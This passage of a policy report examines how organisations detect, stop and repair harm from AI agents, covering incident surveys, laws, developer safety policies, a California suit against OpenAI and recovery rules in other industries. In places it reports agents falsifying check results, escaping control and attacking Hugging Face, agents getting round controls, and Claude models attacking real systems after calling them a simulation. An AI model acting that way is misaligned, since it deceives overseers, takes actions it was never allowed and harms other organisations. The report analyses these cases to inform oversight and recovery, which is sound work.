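The largest gap in these experiments is how agents respond to irreversible acts. AIR gives such acts no repair score, and STRATUS tries to avoid them. Dokme and colleagues examined 30 runs step by step and found nine errors that were impossible to fix once the agent had made them, and 14 others that were still fixable at the end of the run. Even when harm can't be undone, an agent can respond to it well or badly. For example, an agent that emails a customer's address to a stranger should stop, report the disclosure accurately and ask the stranger to delete the message, and researchers could score each of these steps.

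The experiments also leave out the people who make decisions during an incident. Li's raters compared plans without time pressure, and the customers in SecondChance were simulated. At the shop, much of the delay came from waiting for a manager. An automatic repair would have avoided that wait, but it might have restored the whole database and erased the day's orders. Researchers could give a repair agent to half of a group of duty engineers and compare the two halves on time to stop and accuracy of the restored data, as in the shop's drill.

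None of these experiments tested an agent repairing records while several others were changing them. STRATUS avoids this situation by letting only one agent make changes at a time, which would be impractical for a business whose customer-service, courier and purchasing agents all work at once. If one agent corrects an address while another is booking a courier, the parcel may still go to the old address. Agents can also reuse what earlier agents left behind, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026.

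There is little evidence on whether an agent should repair its own damage. In AIR, the same agent causes the harm, judges whether an incident has occurred and carries out the repair. But the incidents came from tasks designed to lead the agent into trouble, so it had no particular reason to hide them. In SecondChance, most models had to repair another model's error. An agent that has caused harm while pursuing a goal may still pursue it after the alarm. It could decide that no incident has occurred, or falsify the results of the check, as some of OpenAI's agents did with their commands. A fair test would assign the repair to such an agent in half the trials and to a separate agent in the other half, and score both from a log that neither can alter.

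## What organisations have in place and what rules require

Automatic repair is still mostly experimental. Companies that run agents today rely on staff to know which agents they have, stop them and repair the damage, and surveys from 2026 suggest that many companies would struggle to do this. The surveys are a poor guide to how common incidents are, because their figures for the share of organisations that have had one range from 18% to 98%.

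### How many organisations have had an incident

The Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports a January 2026 online survey of 418 IT and security professionals, 65% of whom reported at least one agent-related incident in the previous 12 months. The alliance's announcement doesn't include the question's wording. The survey's sponsor, Token Security, gives the closest description in *65 Percent of Enterprises Have Already Experienced AI Agent Security Incidents*, which refers to a security incident "involving an AI agent or autonomous workflow". That could cover an agent that deletes a database, an agent whose password someone steals, or an ordinary automated process that goes wrong.

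Token Security, which sells tools for finding and controlling agents, paid for the survey and wrote the questions with the alliance. The company stood to benefit from a broad question, though this doesn't make the answers false.

The Cloud Security Alliance ran a similar survey of 445 professionals in late 2025 for another vendor, Zenity. *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) found that 47% reported a security incident in the past year. Incidents may have become more common in the months between the surveys, but different questions or respondents could also explain the gap.

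The surveys differ by more than chance can explain, since even a random sample of 418 people would usually be accurate to within five percentage points. Much of the variation comes from who answered. NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026) is unusual in printing its question: "Has your organization experienced a security incident related to AI agents?" Of its 164 respondents, 19.5% said yes, but 46% worked at organisations that hadn't started using agents. If none of those organisations had had an incident, the share among the rest would be about 36%.

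The 98% comes from Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026), which counts "disruptive" incidents. All 804 respondents were senior managers at companies with live agents and annual revenue of at least $500 million. A company of that size may run hundreds of agents, so it could easily have had at least one disruptive incident. The sponsor, Rubrik, sells software for undoing agents' mistakes.

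Survey results depend just as much on what counts as an incident. The software vendor Gravitee found that 88% of organisations had "experienced or suspected" a security or privacy incident (CIO Dive, 2026), a definition that includes suspicions that turned out to be wrong. Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* gives the sample as 750 technology managers in the US and UK.

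Counting near-misses can also raise a headline figure. In VentureBeat's *The agent security gap*, 54% of 107 respondents reported an incident or a near-miss, but only 18% reported a confirmed incident. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* covers a survey of 202 technology and security leaders by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) for the vendor Cequence. In that survey, 29% reported measurable harm and another 35.6% caught a near-miss. The two groups add up to about 65%, the figure in the headline.

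| Survey | Sponsor | Respondents | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat | None named | 107 volunteers at companies with more than 100 employees | Confirmed incident | 18% |
| NeuralTrust | NeuralTrust, a security vendor | 164 security and data leaders, many without agents | Security incident, no time limit | 19.5% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Zenity | 445 IT and security staff | Security incident in the past year | 47% |
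| Cloud Security Alliance | Token Security | 418 IT and security staff | Agent-related incident in the past year | 65% |
| Infosecurity Magazine, on EMA | Cequence | 202 technology and security leaders | Agent acted outside its intended scope | 65% |
| Gravitee | Gravitee | 750 technology managers | Experienced or suspected incident | 88% |
| Economist Enterprise | Rubrik | 804 senior managers at large companies with live agents | Disruptive incident | 98% |

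Press releases sometimes exaggerate the results further. NeuralTrust asked about an "incident", but its summary uses "breach" for the same 19.5% figure. In the Zenity survey, 53% of organisations had seen an agent exceed its permissions, but Zenity's chief executive called such violations routine for nine in ten organisations, apparently because only 8% of respondents said they never happen.

The most useful figures are probably the 18% with a confirmed incident and the 29% with measurable harm, because both surveys separated harm from near-misses. They suggest that harmful incidents are fairly common among companies that use agents heavily. They don't give a rate for all companies, since VentureBeat's respondents chose to take part. EMA's respondents worked at companies with at least 1,000 employees that were already deploying or evaluating agents, according to Compare the Cloud's *Enterprises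 trust their AI agents are scoped correctly*, and TechInformed reports that 71% were at organisations based in North America.

The surveys are even less reliable on the cost of incidents. In the Token Security survey, respondents reported a material effect on the business from every incident. DSIT and Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), a UK government survey of ordinary cyberattacks and breaches, uses a representative sample. Businesses in that survey put the median cost of their most disruptive breach or attack at £0. Agent incidents may differ in cost from ordinary attacks, but respondents to the vendor's survey may also have forgotten or left out the harmless cases.

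### Finding agents and stopping them

The invented online shop lost 28 minutes because its inventory didn't show what else used the agent's key. Many real organisations don't have a complete list of their agents. In the Token Security survey, 82% had discovered an unknown agent in the past year, although 68% were highly confident that they could see all their agents. EMA found that 47% lacked a reliable inventory. The two surveys used different samples and questions but both found this gap, which makes it one of the better-supported findings.

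Old agents are a particular problem because they can still have working keys after everyone has stopped using them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) reports that only 21% of organisations have a formal process for retiring agents, and 19% are highly confident that they fully retire them. EMA found that credentials from many abandoned pilot projects were still in place.

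VentureBeat also found that 47 of 74 organisations where some agents shared credentials had had an incident or near-miss, compared with 9 of 22 where every agent had its own. VentureBeat suggests that this difference is significant, but it falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Company size could also explain some of the difference, since larger companies might be more likely both to share credentials and to have incidents.

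Most organisations expect stopping an agent to take hours. In EMA's survey, 32.2% said they could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, while 54.5% said they needed hours and manual work. In the Zenity survey, 58% said detection and response take at least five hours, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Ellison (2026), in *Enterprises Are Running AI Agents in Production. Most Can’t Control Them*, reports that 60% of organisations can't terminate a misbehaving agent at all, a figure that seems to come from the vendor Kiteworks. That is hard to reconcile with EMA's results unless the two surveys asked about different things.

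ISACA, an association for auditors and security professionals, asked about AI systems in general. *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) found that 56% didn't know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident. *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026) reported that another 32% believed they could do it within an hour. ISACA separately reported that in Europe, 59% didn't know and 21% thought they could do it within half an hour.

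An auditor who doesn't know the answer may work with an engineer who does, so the 56% doesn't mean that most organisations can't stop their systems. Even the confident answers are uncertain unless someone has timed a shutdown.

### Written plans and rehearsals

The UK survey gives a baseline for incident planning, though it covers cyberattacks rather than agents. It found that 25% of all businesses and 76% of large businesses had a formal response plan. Among businesses that were using AI, adopting it or considering it, 24% had any security practices for managing its risks, which is about 7% of all UK businesses.

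In ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*, only 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding an AI system and tested it regularly. The true share could be higher, because 39% didn't know whether such a process existed.

Survey results on recovery depend on what counts as a test. In Economist Enterprise's survey, 95% of large companies had targets for how quickly to recover, but nearly half of those targets were informal or vague. Only 30% had robust, fully tested ways to roll back an agent's actions, and 43% said their recovery processes left out some agents or types of incident. Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026) covers a poll by Keepit, a backup vendor, in which around 90% had evaluated a large-scale data recovery at least once and 32% tested their plans monthly, but 52% doubted that their plans covered agents.

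A test of rebuilding a whole database doesn't show that staff can repair only the records an agent changed. For such a repair, they also need to know what the agent did. In EMA's survey, just over 46% of respondents couldn't easily produce a full record of one agent's actions over the previous 30 days.

EMA recommends, but does not require, that companies build automatic detection and containment before they expand their use of agents. This is close to a recovery condition, but EMA does not ask companies to show that they can repair the damage agents cause.

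### Legal duties

The law could require organisations to report incidents, have a response plan, rehearse it, and demonstrate recovery before they use an agent more widely. Most new AI laws concentrate on reporting, and place the duty on companies that develop powerful models rather than on businesses that run agents.

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents without undue delay. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2026. A serious incident leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

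Developers of general-purpose models can follow the EU's code of practice as one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Act requires them to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code sets deadlines for the first report: two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. Developers that sign the code also agree to send updates while an incident continues and to keep a security team that can handle breaches and recover from them. The code has no provision for practising how to stop a model that misbehaves.

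The Act has stricter rules for AI in high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets a job or a loan. Providers must report serious incidents, usually within 15 days, and design their systems so that a person can stop them safely. These rules were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for most such uses. An agent that corrects delivery addresses would probably not be high-risk.

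If the shop operated in the EU, it would have more obligations under an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The deletion of customer accounts would probably count as a personal data breach, even without an attacker. The shop would have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of discovering the breach, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk. The GDPR also requires security suited to the risk, including, where appropriate, the ability to restore personal data promptly and regular tests of security measures.

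This law has applied since 2018 and comes closest, among those considered here, to requiring organisations to rehearse recovery. It covers only personal data, though, and a company can usually give an agent new permissions without first repeating the test. PocketOS lost rental bookings, which contain personal data, but a company whose agent deleted machine settings might not have to report the incident to anyone.

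California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models, those trained with the most computing power, to publish a safety framework that covers how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. They must report such an incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

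The definition is narrow. It covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control or from stolen models, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. OpenAI might still have had to report it under the deception rule because some of the agents falsified results, but lawyers could argue either way.

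New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act largely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework specifically for AI agents in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit what agents can access, require human approval for significant actions, plan how to take a faulty agent offline, test agents before deployment and introduce them gradually. The framework doesn't make a recovery test a condition of wider rollout, though gradual introduction would be a natural point for one.

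The table also includes the voluntary US practices of October 2026.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Report incidents | Have a response plan | Rehearse it | Show recovery before wider use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general models | In force | Yes, without undue delay | No explicit duty | No | No |
| EU code of practice | In use; voluntary | First report within 2 to 15 days | Partly, for security breaches | No response drill | No |
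| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Mostly postponed to December 2027 | Yes, usually within 15 days | Partly: reporting procedures and a means of stopping | No | No |
| GDPR | In force | Personal data breaches, usually within 72 hours | Partly: ability to restore data | Regular tests of security measures | No |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Yes, usually within 15 days | Yes, in a published framework | No | No |
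| New York's RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Yes, within 72 hours | Yes, in a published framework | No | No |
| Singapore's agent framework | Voluntary | No duty | Recommends ways to take agents offline | No response drill | Recommends gradual introduction only |
| US practices | Voluntary | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Only a check of containment before a restart |

The last column lists no duties. Some other industries already have such a duty, so lawmakers could impose one here but have chosen not to.

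### What the leading developers promise

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a safety policy for their most capable models. The requirements in these policies mostly depend on what a model can do. An agent that deleted a customer's database wouldn't trigger a pause under any of them unless the incident also revealed a dangerous capability.

| Policy | What can trigger a pause | Who decides | Recovery test before more autonomy |
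|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | A model reaches a "High" or "Critical" level of capability without adequate safeguards | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | No |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3, February 2026 | A judgement that catastrophic risk is significant while Anthropic leads the field | The chief executive and a designated safety officer | No |
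| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | A model reaches a critical capability level without an adequate safety case | Internal governance bodies | No |

OpenAI's framework is the firmest about pausing development. A model with "High" capability in an area such as hacking needs safeguards before release. At the "Critical" level, it also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI says it would halt further work until it had worked out what those safeguards should be.

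Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3 replaced this with a weaker promise to delay under certain conditions, along with regular public reports on risk. Version 2 had also promised exercises to practise pausing training, responding to the theft of a model and restricting access in an emergency. These exercises concerned emergencies at Anthropic rather than harm done by a customer's agent.

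Google DeepMind's framework requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, before the company releases a model that has reached a critical capability level. A safety case could include evidence from a recovery drill, but the framework doesn't require it.

The people listed in the third column approve releases and safeguards, but none of the policies specifies who may restart a deployed agent after an incident. OpenAI's changes after July come closer, since they require separate approval for each workload.

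SB 53 gives such policies some legal force by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If OpenAI added a recovery test to its published framework, the state could penalise it for skipping the test, so companies also have a reason to word their commitments vaguely.

### Proposals for wider reporting

Several proposals would go beyond current laws. In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, urged the British government to set up a system for reporting AI incidents. The White House task force's demand for immediate disclosure is stricter than SB 53's deadlines.

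The case for a legal duty to report incidents is strong because voluntary reporting misses many of them. Among UK businesses that identified a breach or attack, only 40% reported their most disruptive one to anyone outside the organisation. A mandatory system could also use a single definition of an incident, which would have prevented most of the confusion across the surveys.

The main objection to mandatory incident reporting is the burden on companies and on the authority that reads the reports. If every blocked action counted as a near-miss, a large company might file thousands of reports a week. A sensible first version would cover incidents that caused real harm or lasted beyond a set time, and let companies report near-misses voluntarily. Each report should give the time to stop and the share of damage the company repaired. The authority would also need to know how many agents companies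 run, since a count of incidents alone can't show whether agents are becoming safer.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Courts might create a duty before legislators do. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI allegedly knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that agents had escaped.

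The complaint's first page relies on California's unfair competition law and a public nuisance law, not on SB 53. A public nuisance is, roughly, conduct that unreasonably harms or endangers the public. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards.

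If California wins, the judge could order specific precautions. For example, before resuming a dangerous test, OpenAI might have to show an outside auditor that it can find and stop every copy of a model. A settlement could include the same requirement. A court order or settlement would bind only OpenAI, but other developers would have good reason to take similar precautions in case a state sued them.

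The suit could also fill gaps in the public record. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its August report, OpenAI said its own staff found the link on 20 July and then contacted Hugging Face. These accounts may refer to different moments. Sworn testimony could resolve this and establish who approved the restart on 7 July and what they knew at the time.

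This route is slow and uncertain, and it best suits dramatic cases, such as an attack by hundreds of agents on another company, which can plausibly endanger the public. A shop that loses its own customers' order histories is much less likely to face a nuisance claim, and its customers would have to rely on data protection law or their contracts.

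## Industries where permission depends on a demonstrated emergency response

None of the main AI laws makes an organisation demonstrate recovery before it gives an agent more freedom, but regulators of some older hazards have similar requirements. A US nuclear plant must hold an emergency exercise before it can run at full power. An airline must show it can handle an engine failure before it flies twin-engine jets far from an airport. Makers of driverless cars in California sign promises about how they will handle emergencies. European banks must test their recovery from computer failures, though they can usually expand without passing those tests first.

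| Industry | What the operator must show | To whom | How often | If it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | An exercise with state and local governments | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), advised by FEMA | Within two years before the first full-power licence, then every two years | No full-power licence; for a running plant, a repeat exercise and possibly a shutdown |
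| Twin-engine airliners in the US | Few engine failures, and a validation flight | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Before approval, with engine failures monitored afterwards | No approval, or an investigation and possible limits |
| Driverless cars in California | Test miles, a safety case and signed certifications | The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Before deployment and before certain expansions | Refusal, restrictions or suspension |
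| EU banks | Recovery tests, plus simulated attacks at the most important banks | Financial supervisors | Yearly, with simulated attacks usually every three years | Orders to fix the problem, and possible penalties |

### Nuclear plants

The US requirement dates from the aftermath of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. Under the federal rule, as reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Appendix E to Part 50* as of August 2026, a nuclear plant may run at up to 5% of its rated power before federal officials decide whether the surrounding area is ready for an accident. To run above 5% for the first time at a site, the owner must have held an emergency exercise with state and local governments within the previous two years. If more than a year has passed since that exercise, staff must rehearse the on-site part again.

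The exercise is much more demanding than a tabletop because participants mobilise people and equipment, although residents don't have to leave their homes. Plant staff must be able to declare an emergency within 15 minutes of the instruments showing one, and to notify state and local officials within another 15. The plan must also name alternates for the people in charge of communications. The invented online shop would have failed that requirement because its operations manager had no deputy.

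Once a plant has its licence, it repeats the exercise every two years. Over each eight-year cycle, organisers must vary the scenarios and include an attack on the plant and an accident that releases little or no radiation. They must also avoid scenarios that let participants anticipate the right response. If the NRC can't conclude from an exercise that responders would protect the public, the plant has to hold another. Under a related rule, the NRC must consider shutting down a running plant if serious weaknesses remain after four months.

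These exercises mainly test whether people can limit the harm from an accident. For recovery, the plan need only describe the criteria for re-entering and restarting the plant. So even this strict rule would leave out much of what a company needs to practise for an agent incident, such as restoring customers' records.

The NRC has also relaxed the timing of emergency exercises. *Production and Utilization Facilities; Timing Requirements for Full Participation Emergency Preparedness Exercises* (NRC, 1987) allowed the full participation exercise to take place up to two years before a plant receives its licence, instead of one. After a petition from a Virginia utility, the NRC (1996) required plants to repeat exercises of their own plans every two years instead of every year.

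In July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed letting all types of reactor use performance-based emergency planning, which is judged more by results than by prescribed arrangements. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reports possible savings of up to $1.86 billion from the whole package of proposed changes, but gives no separate figure for emergency planning. The proposal was still pending in late October. By then, gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (2026) reports, the NRC had finalised a different rule, its first major change to reactor regulations under a presidential order to speed up licensing.

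### The dispute over Shoreham

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) built the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, New York. In 1983 Suffolk County concluded that residents could not evacuate safely, and the county and the state refused to help plan an evacuation. LILCO responded with a plan in which its own employees would do much of the governments' work, such as directing traffic.

An NRC licensing board accepted most of the Long Island Lighting Company's (LILCO's) emergency plan in April 1985. But according to the NRC's record of LILCO's appeal, the board also found that the company had no legal authority to carry out important parts of it. Suffolk County then made it a crime to play the role of county officials in an exercise that its legislature opposed. A court overturned this law on 10 February 1986, three days before the exercise (*Long Island Lighting Co. v. County of Suffolk*,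 Environmental Law Reporter, 1986).

FEMA agreed to review the exercise only if it didn't have to decide whether the area was prepared. GAO's *Emergency Preparedness*, a report by Congress's audit office, explains that FEMA thought it couldn't judge preparedness unless the governments took part or LILCO gained the authority to carry out its plan. In December 1987 the NRC's licensing board ruled that the exercise had covered too little. Early the next year, in its decision on the results, the board found fundamental flaws in the plan.

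LILCO held another exercise in June 1988. NRC's *Concluding Initial Decision on Emergency Planning* (1988) ended the board's case in the company's favour that September, after the board had dismissed the governments from the case for failing to provide evidence. The NRC granted a full-power licence in April 1989, but LILCO had already agreed to sell the plant to the state for one dollar so that the plant could be closed. Shoreham had cost more than $5 billion and never ran above 5% of its rated power.

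The exercise helped find faults in LILCO's plan, but it couldn't show how the county's police would behave in a real accident because they didn't take part. It also gave two governments that opposed the plant a way to delay it, which is a serious objection to any demonstration that needs other people's cooperation. In 1987 the NRC decided to assume that officials would do their best in a real emergency, and the current rule doesn't require governments to take part if they refuse.

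A company that runs agents could face a smaller version of this problem if it relied on a hosting provider to recover from an incident. PocketOS, for example, needed Railway to recover its recent data. A drill without the provider would test only what the company could do alone.

### Twin-engine airliners

A US airline may not normally fly a twin-engine airliner more than 60 minutes from a suitable airport, measured at the speed it can fly on one engine. To go further, it needs approval for extended operations, or ETOPS. Since 1985 the FAA has allowed longer distances in steps, first 120 minutes and then 180.

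The approval covers a particular combination of aircraft and engine. For a combination already in service, the FAA's *Appendix K* bases approval on how often engines have shut down in flight across the world fleet. The fleet normally needs at least 250,000 engine-hours of experience first.

| Approved diversion time | Highest rate of engine shutdowns | One shutdown per |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours | 20,000 engine-hours |
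| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours | 50,000 engine-hours |
| More than 180 minutes | 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours | 100,000 engine-hours |

According to CustomsMobile's September 2026 copy of the appendix, a fleet that meets the 120-minute limit but not the 180-minute limit also needs a list of fixes that would lower its rate to 0.02.

At a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, the remaining engine would have about a 1 in 17,000 chance of stopping during a three-hour diversion, assuming the two engine failures are independent. At the same rate, about five shutdowns would occur in 250,000 engine-hours, so the FAA can examine real failures as well as a long record of success.

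The airline also has to show that its staff can handle a diversion. The FAA's guidance for airlines, *AC 120-42B* (2008), calls for a validation flight that FAA inspectors observe. The crew must deal with simulated emergencies, such as the loss of an engine and of normal electrical power, unless inspectors have already seen them do this in a simulator. Dispatchers and maintenance staff have to support the flight as they would in normal service.

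Small extensions have conditions too. An airline with 120-minute approval can apply for 138 minutes, but under the rule on CustomsMobile it must train its mechanics, dispatchers and crews in the differences between the two approvals. After approval, it must keep monitoring its engines. If engine shutdowns exceed a set rate, it must look for a common cause and report to the FAA within 30 days.

In *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (Federal Register, 2007), the FAA linked the ETOPS requirements to better engine reliability. Engines would probably have improved anyway as designs advanced, but airlines had a strong reason to meet the requirements because a direct route saves fuel and time.

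An Air Transat flight across the Atlantic in August 2001 exposed a weakness in the calculation. The crew didn't recognise a fuel leak in one engine and fed fuel from the good side of the aircraft to the leaking side until both engines stopped. The crew glided the plane to an airport in the Azores, and all 306 people survived. Both engines failed from the same cause, a loss of fuel that the crew's response made worse. The 2007 rule treated running out of fuel as a safety problem in its own right.

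Agents are especially prone to common-cause failures, since copies of the same model may all misread the same instruction. A company can't assume that ten agents checking one another's work provide ten independent safeguards.

### Driverless cars in California

In August 2023, California's utilities commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city's fire department objected because driverless cars had interfered with its work dozens of times. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the company halved its fleet at the DMV's request.

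On 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. The Cruise car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Its software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, after which moving out of traffic would have been sensible. As with the Air Transat flight, the emergency response added to the harm because it was meant for a different problem.

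The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to show officials a video of the whole crash, but connection problems interfered and nobody mentioned the dragging. In 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report with federal regulators, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding its robotaxi business.

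The suspension shows that a regulator can withdraw permission quickly, in this case within 22 days, and how much the decision depended on information from the company.

California has since tightened its rules. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that makers of ordinary-sized vehicles must complete 50,000 miles of testing at each phase, first with a safety driver and then without one. Since July 2026, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* has required makers of most driverless cars to certify that staff answer emergency services' calls within 30 seconds. The makers must also be able to order their cars out of an emergency area within two minutes of an official's request.

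Both measures are good because a fire crew could time them. But the rules require only certifications and plans, which the company signs under penalty of perjury, and no official has to witness a drill. A certification might be accurate for an ordinary day without showing how the company would respond on a bad one. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights at the same time, and their requests for remote help piled up. A useful drill would therefore have to involve many cars at once.

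In California, an autonomous vehicle company needs new approval to operate in a new area or on a new type of road, to change its hours, or to raise its top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. Most companies must first complete at least 25,000 more test miles. The DMV can also respond to a problem by cutting the fleet, the area or the hours without suspending the whole service.

An operator of AI agents could make a similar list, with items such as permission to delete records or send payments. California's list covers new vehicle models but not ordinary software updates. The operator's list would also need to cover replacing the AI model inside an agent, because that could change the agent's behaviour without changing any of its permissions.

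### Banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, comes closer to requiring tests of recovery itself. Banks must test their continuity plans at least once a year and check the accuracy of their data after an incident. When they restore backups on their own systems, those systems must be separate from the one the data came from. The most important banks must also let testers imitate real attackers on live systems, usually every three years.

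UK regulators ask each bank to decide how much disruption to its important services is tolerable, and then to show that it can stay within that limit in a "severe but plausible" scenario. Banks had until March 2025 to meet this standard. The regulators also run a scheme of simulated attacks on major firms.

A failure at TSB, a British bank, shows why such tests matter. In April 2018 TSB moved millions of customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Service did not return to normal until December. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022, partly for poor planning and weak management of its supplier. Testing the system's capacity before the move could have protected customers, whereas the fine came after they had been harmed.

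Both regimes differ from the 5% limit on a new reactor. A bank that does badly in a test normally has to fix the problem while it stays open, because closing it could harm more people than the weakness would.

### Plans that reassure people without working

The sociologist Lee Clarke studied Shoreham's evacuation plan in his book *Mission Improbable* (1999). He calls some emergency plans "fantasy documents". Organisations produce them for disasters they have little or no experience of, and make them plausible by comparing the disaster with something familiar. Planners for nuclear war, for instance, borrowed from experience with natural disasters. Clarke argues that a detailed plan can persuade the public that someone has a danger under control when nobody does. He doesn't think the planners are necessarily lying, since the plan can persuade them too.

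Oil companies in Alaska had a spill response plan before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989. The plan called for equipment to reach the scene within about five hours, but the first barge took about 14, partly because crews had to load it before it could leave.

An exercise could have revealed that the barge was unloaded, so requiring a demonstration partly answers Clarke's objection, but only if the exercise includes the difficult parts of the response. US nuclear exercises don't require the public to take part, although public behaviour is one of the largest uncertainties. When officials advised the few thousand pregnant women and young children near Three Mile Island to leave, around 144,000 people left.

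Exercises can become a formality too. Japan held national nuclear drills every year before the Fukushima accident in 2011. The Japanese parliament's investigation concluded in 2012 that the drills had become largely cosmetic and had not prepared people for a severe accident. An assessor who only checks that a drill took place would have missed these failings.

The best reply to Clarke is that real evacuations often work, even when they don't follow a plan closely. A 2005 study for the NRC examined 50 large US evacuations, mostly from hazards such as fires, storms and chemical spills, and found that all of them had moved people to safety. Preparation can help people improvise, because they already know one another and have working radios. That is a good argument for planning, but most of those evacuations were from familiar hazards, and Clarke's criticism is strongest for unfamiliar ones.

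No US reactor accident has required a public evacuation since the exercise rule began, so nobody knows how much the exercises would help in one. The rule has clearly led plants to keep trained teams and practise regularly. Its cost is hard to separate from that of other rules, and Shoreham's losses came mainly from the political fight and the plant's own construction costs.

A company could easily write a fantasy document about its agents. A plan that says "disable the agent and restore from backup" sounds complete. PocketOS could have written that plan in good faith, without knowing that its recent backups were on the same volume as its live data.

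### What AI agents lack

The most informative demonstrations in these industries had several features in common. Agents have some of them.

| Feature | Example | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| A stable design | The FAA approves one combination of aircraft and engine | Often lacking, because vendors update models and operators change tools |
| Known ways to fail | An engine stops in flight | Partly: deletions are familiar, but agents also find new routes around controls |
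| A long, comparable record | 250,000 engine-hours | Possible for one fixed version, but a new model weakens it |
| A measurable step | 5% of reactor power, or minutes from an airport | Available, since an operator can grant permissions one at a time |
| An outside assessor who can refuse | FAA inspectors on a validation flight | Rare, and no main AI law requires one for wider autonomy |
| Evidence beyond the operator's own account | Inspectors watching the crew | Possible if the agent can't alter the logs and an outsider can read them |

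The most serious difference is that AI agents lack a stable design. An operator could freeze one version of an agent for several months, but would have to delay improvements, perhaps including security fixes. The operator also might not control when the freeze ends, because the vendor could withdraw the old model.

Unlike an engine, an AI model can sometimes recognise a test, and it might behave more carefully as a result. It can also behave less carefully. In Anthropic's tests, Claude models attacked real systems after writing that they were in a simulation. Inspectors would therefore learn more from whether staff could stop an agent and repair a planted error than from the agent's good behaviour during the test.

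Emergency response is easier to test realistically for agents than for reactors or airliners, because a company can cheaply copy an agent and its database and cause a serious failure in the copy. The FAA can't crash an airliner to see how the airline responds, but a company can repeat a test that destroys copied customer records as often as it likes.

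## Should recovery be shown before an agent is allowed to do more?

Most proposals for giving agents more autonomy base the decision on how well the agent does its work, and few require the organisation to show that it could stop the agent and repair the damage when the work goes wrong. For example, an agent could correct 1,000 delivery addresses without a mistake at a company that does not know how to restore an address if the agent gets one wrong.

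### How current proposals widen autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. An operator plans the work and asks the agent for help. A collaborator shares the work and can take over at any time. A consultant gives advice while the agent plans and acts. An approver deals only with obstacles and important decisions, and an observer can only read the logs or press an emergency off switch.

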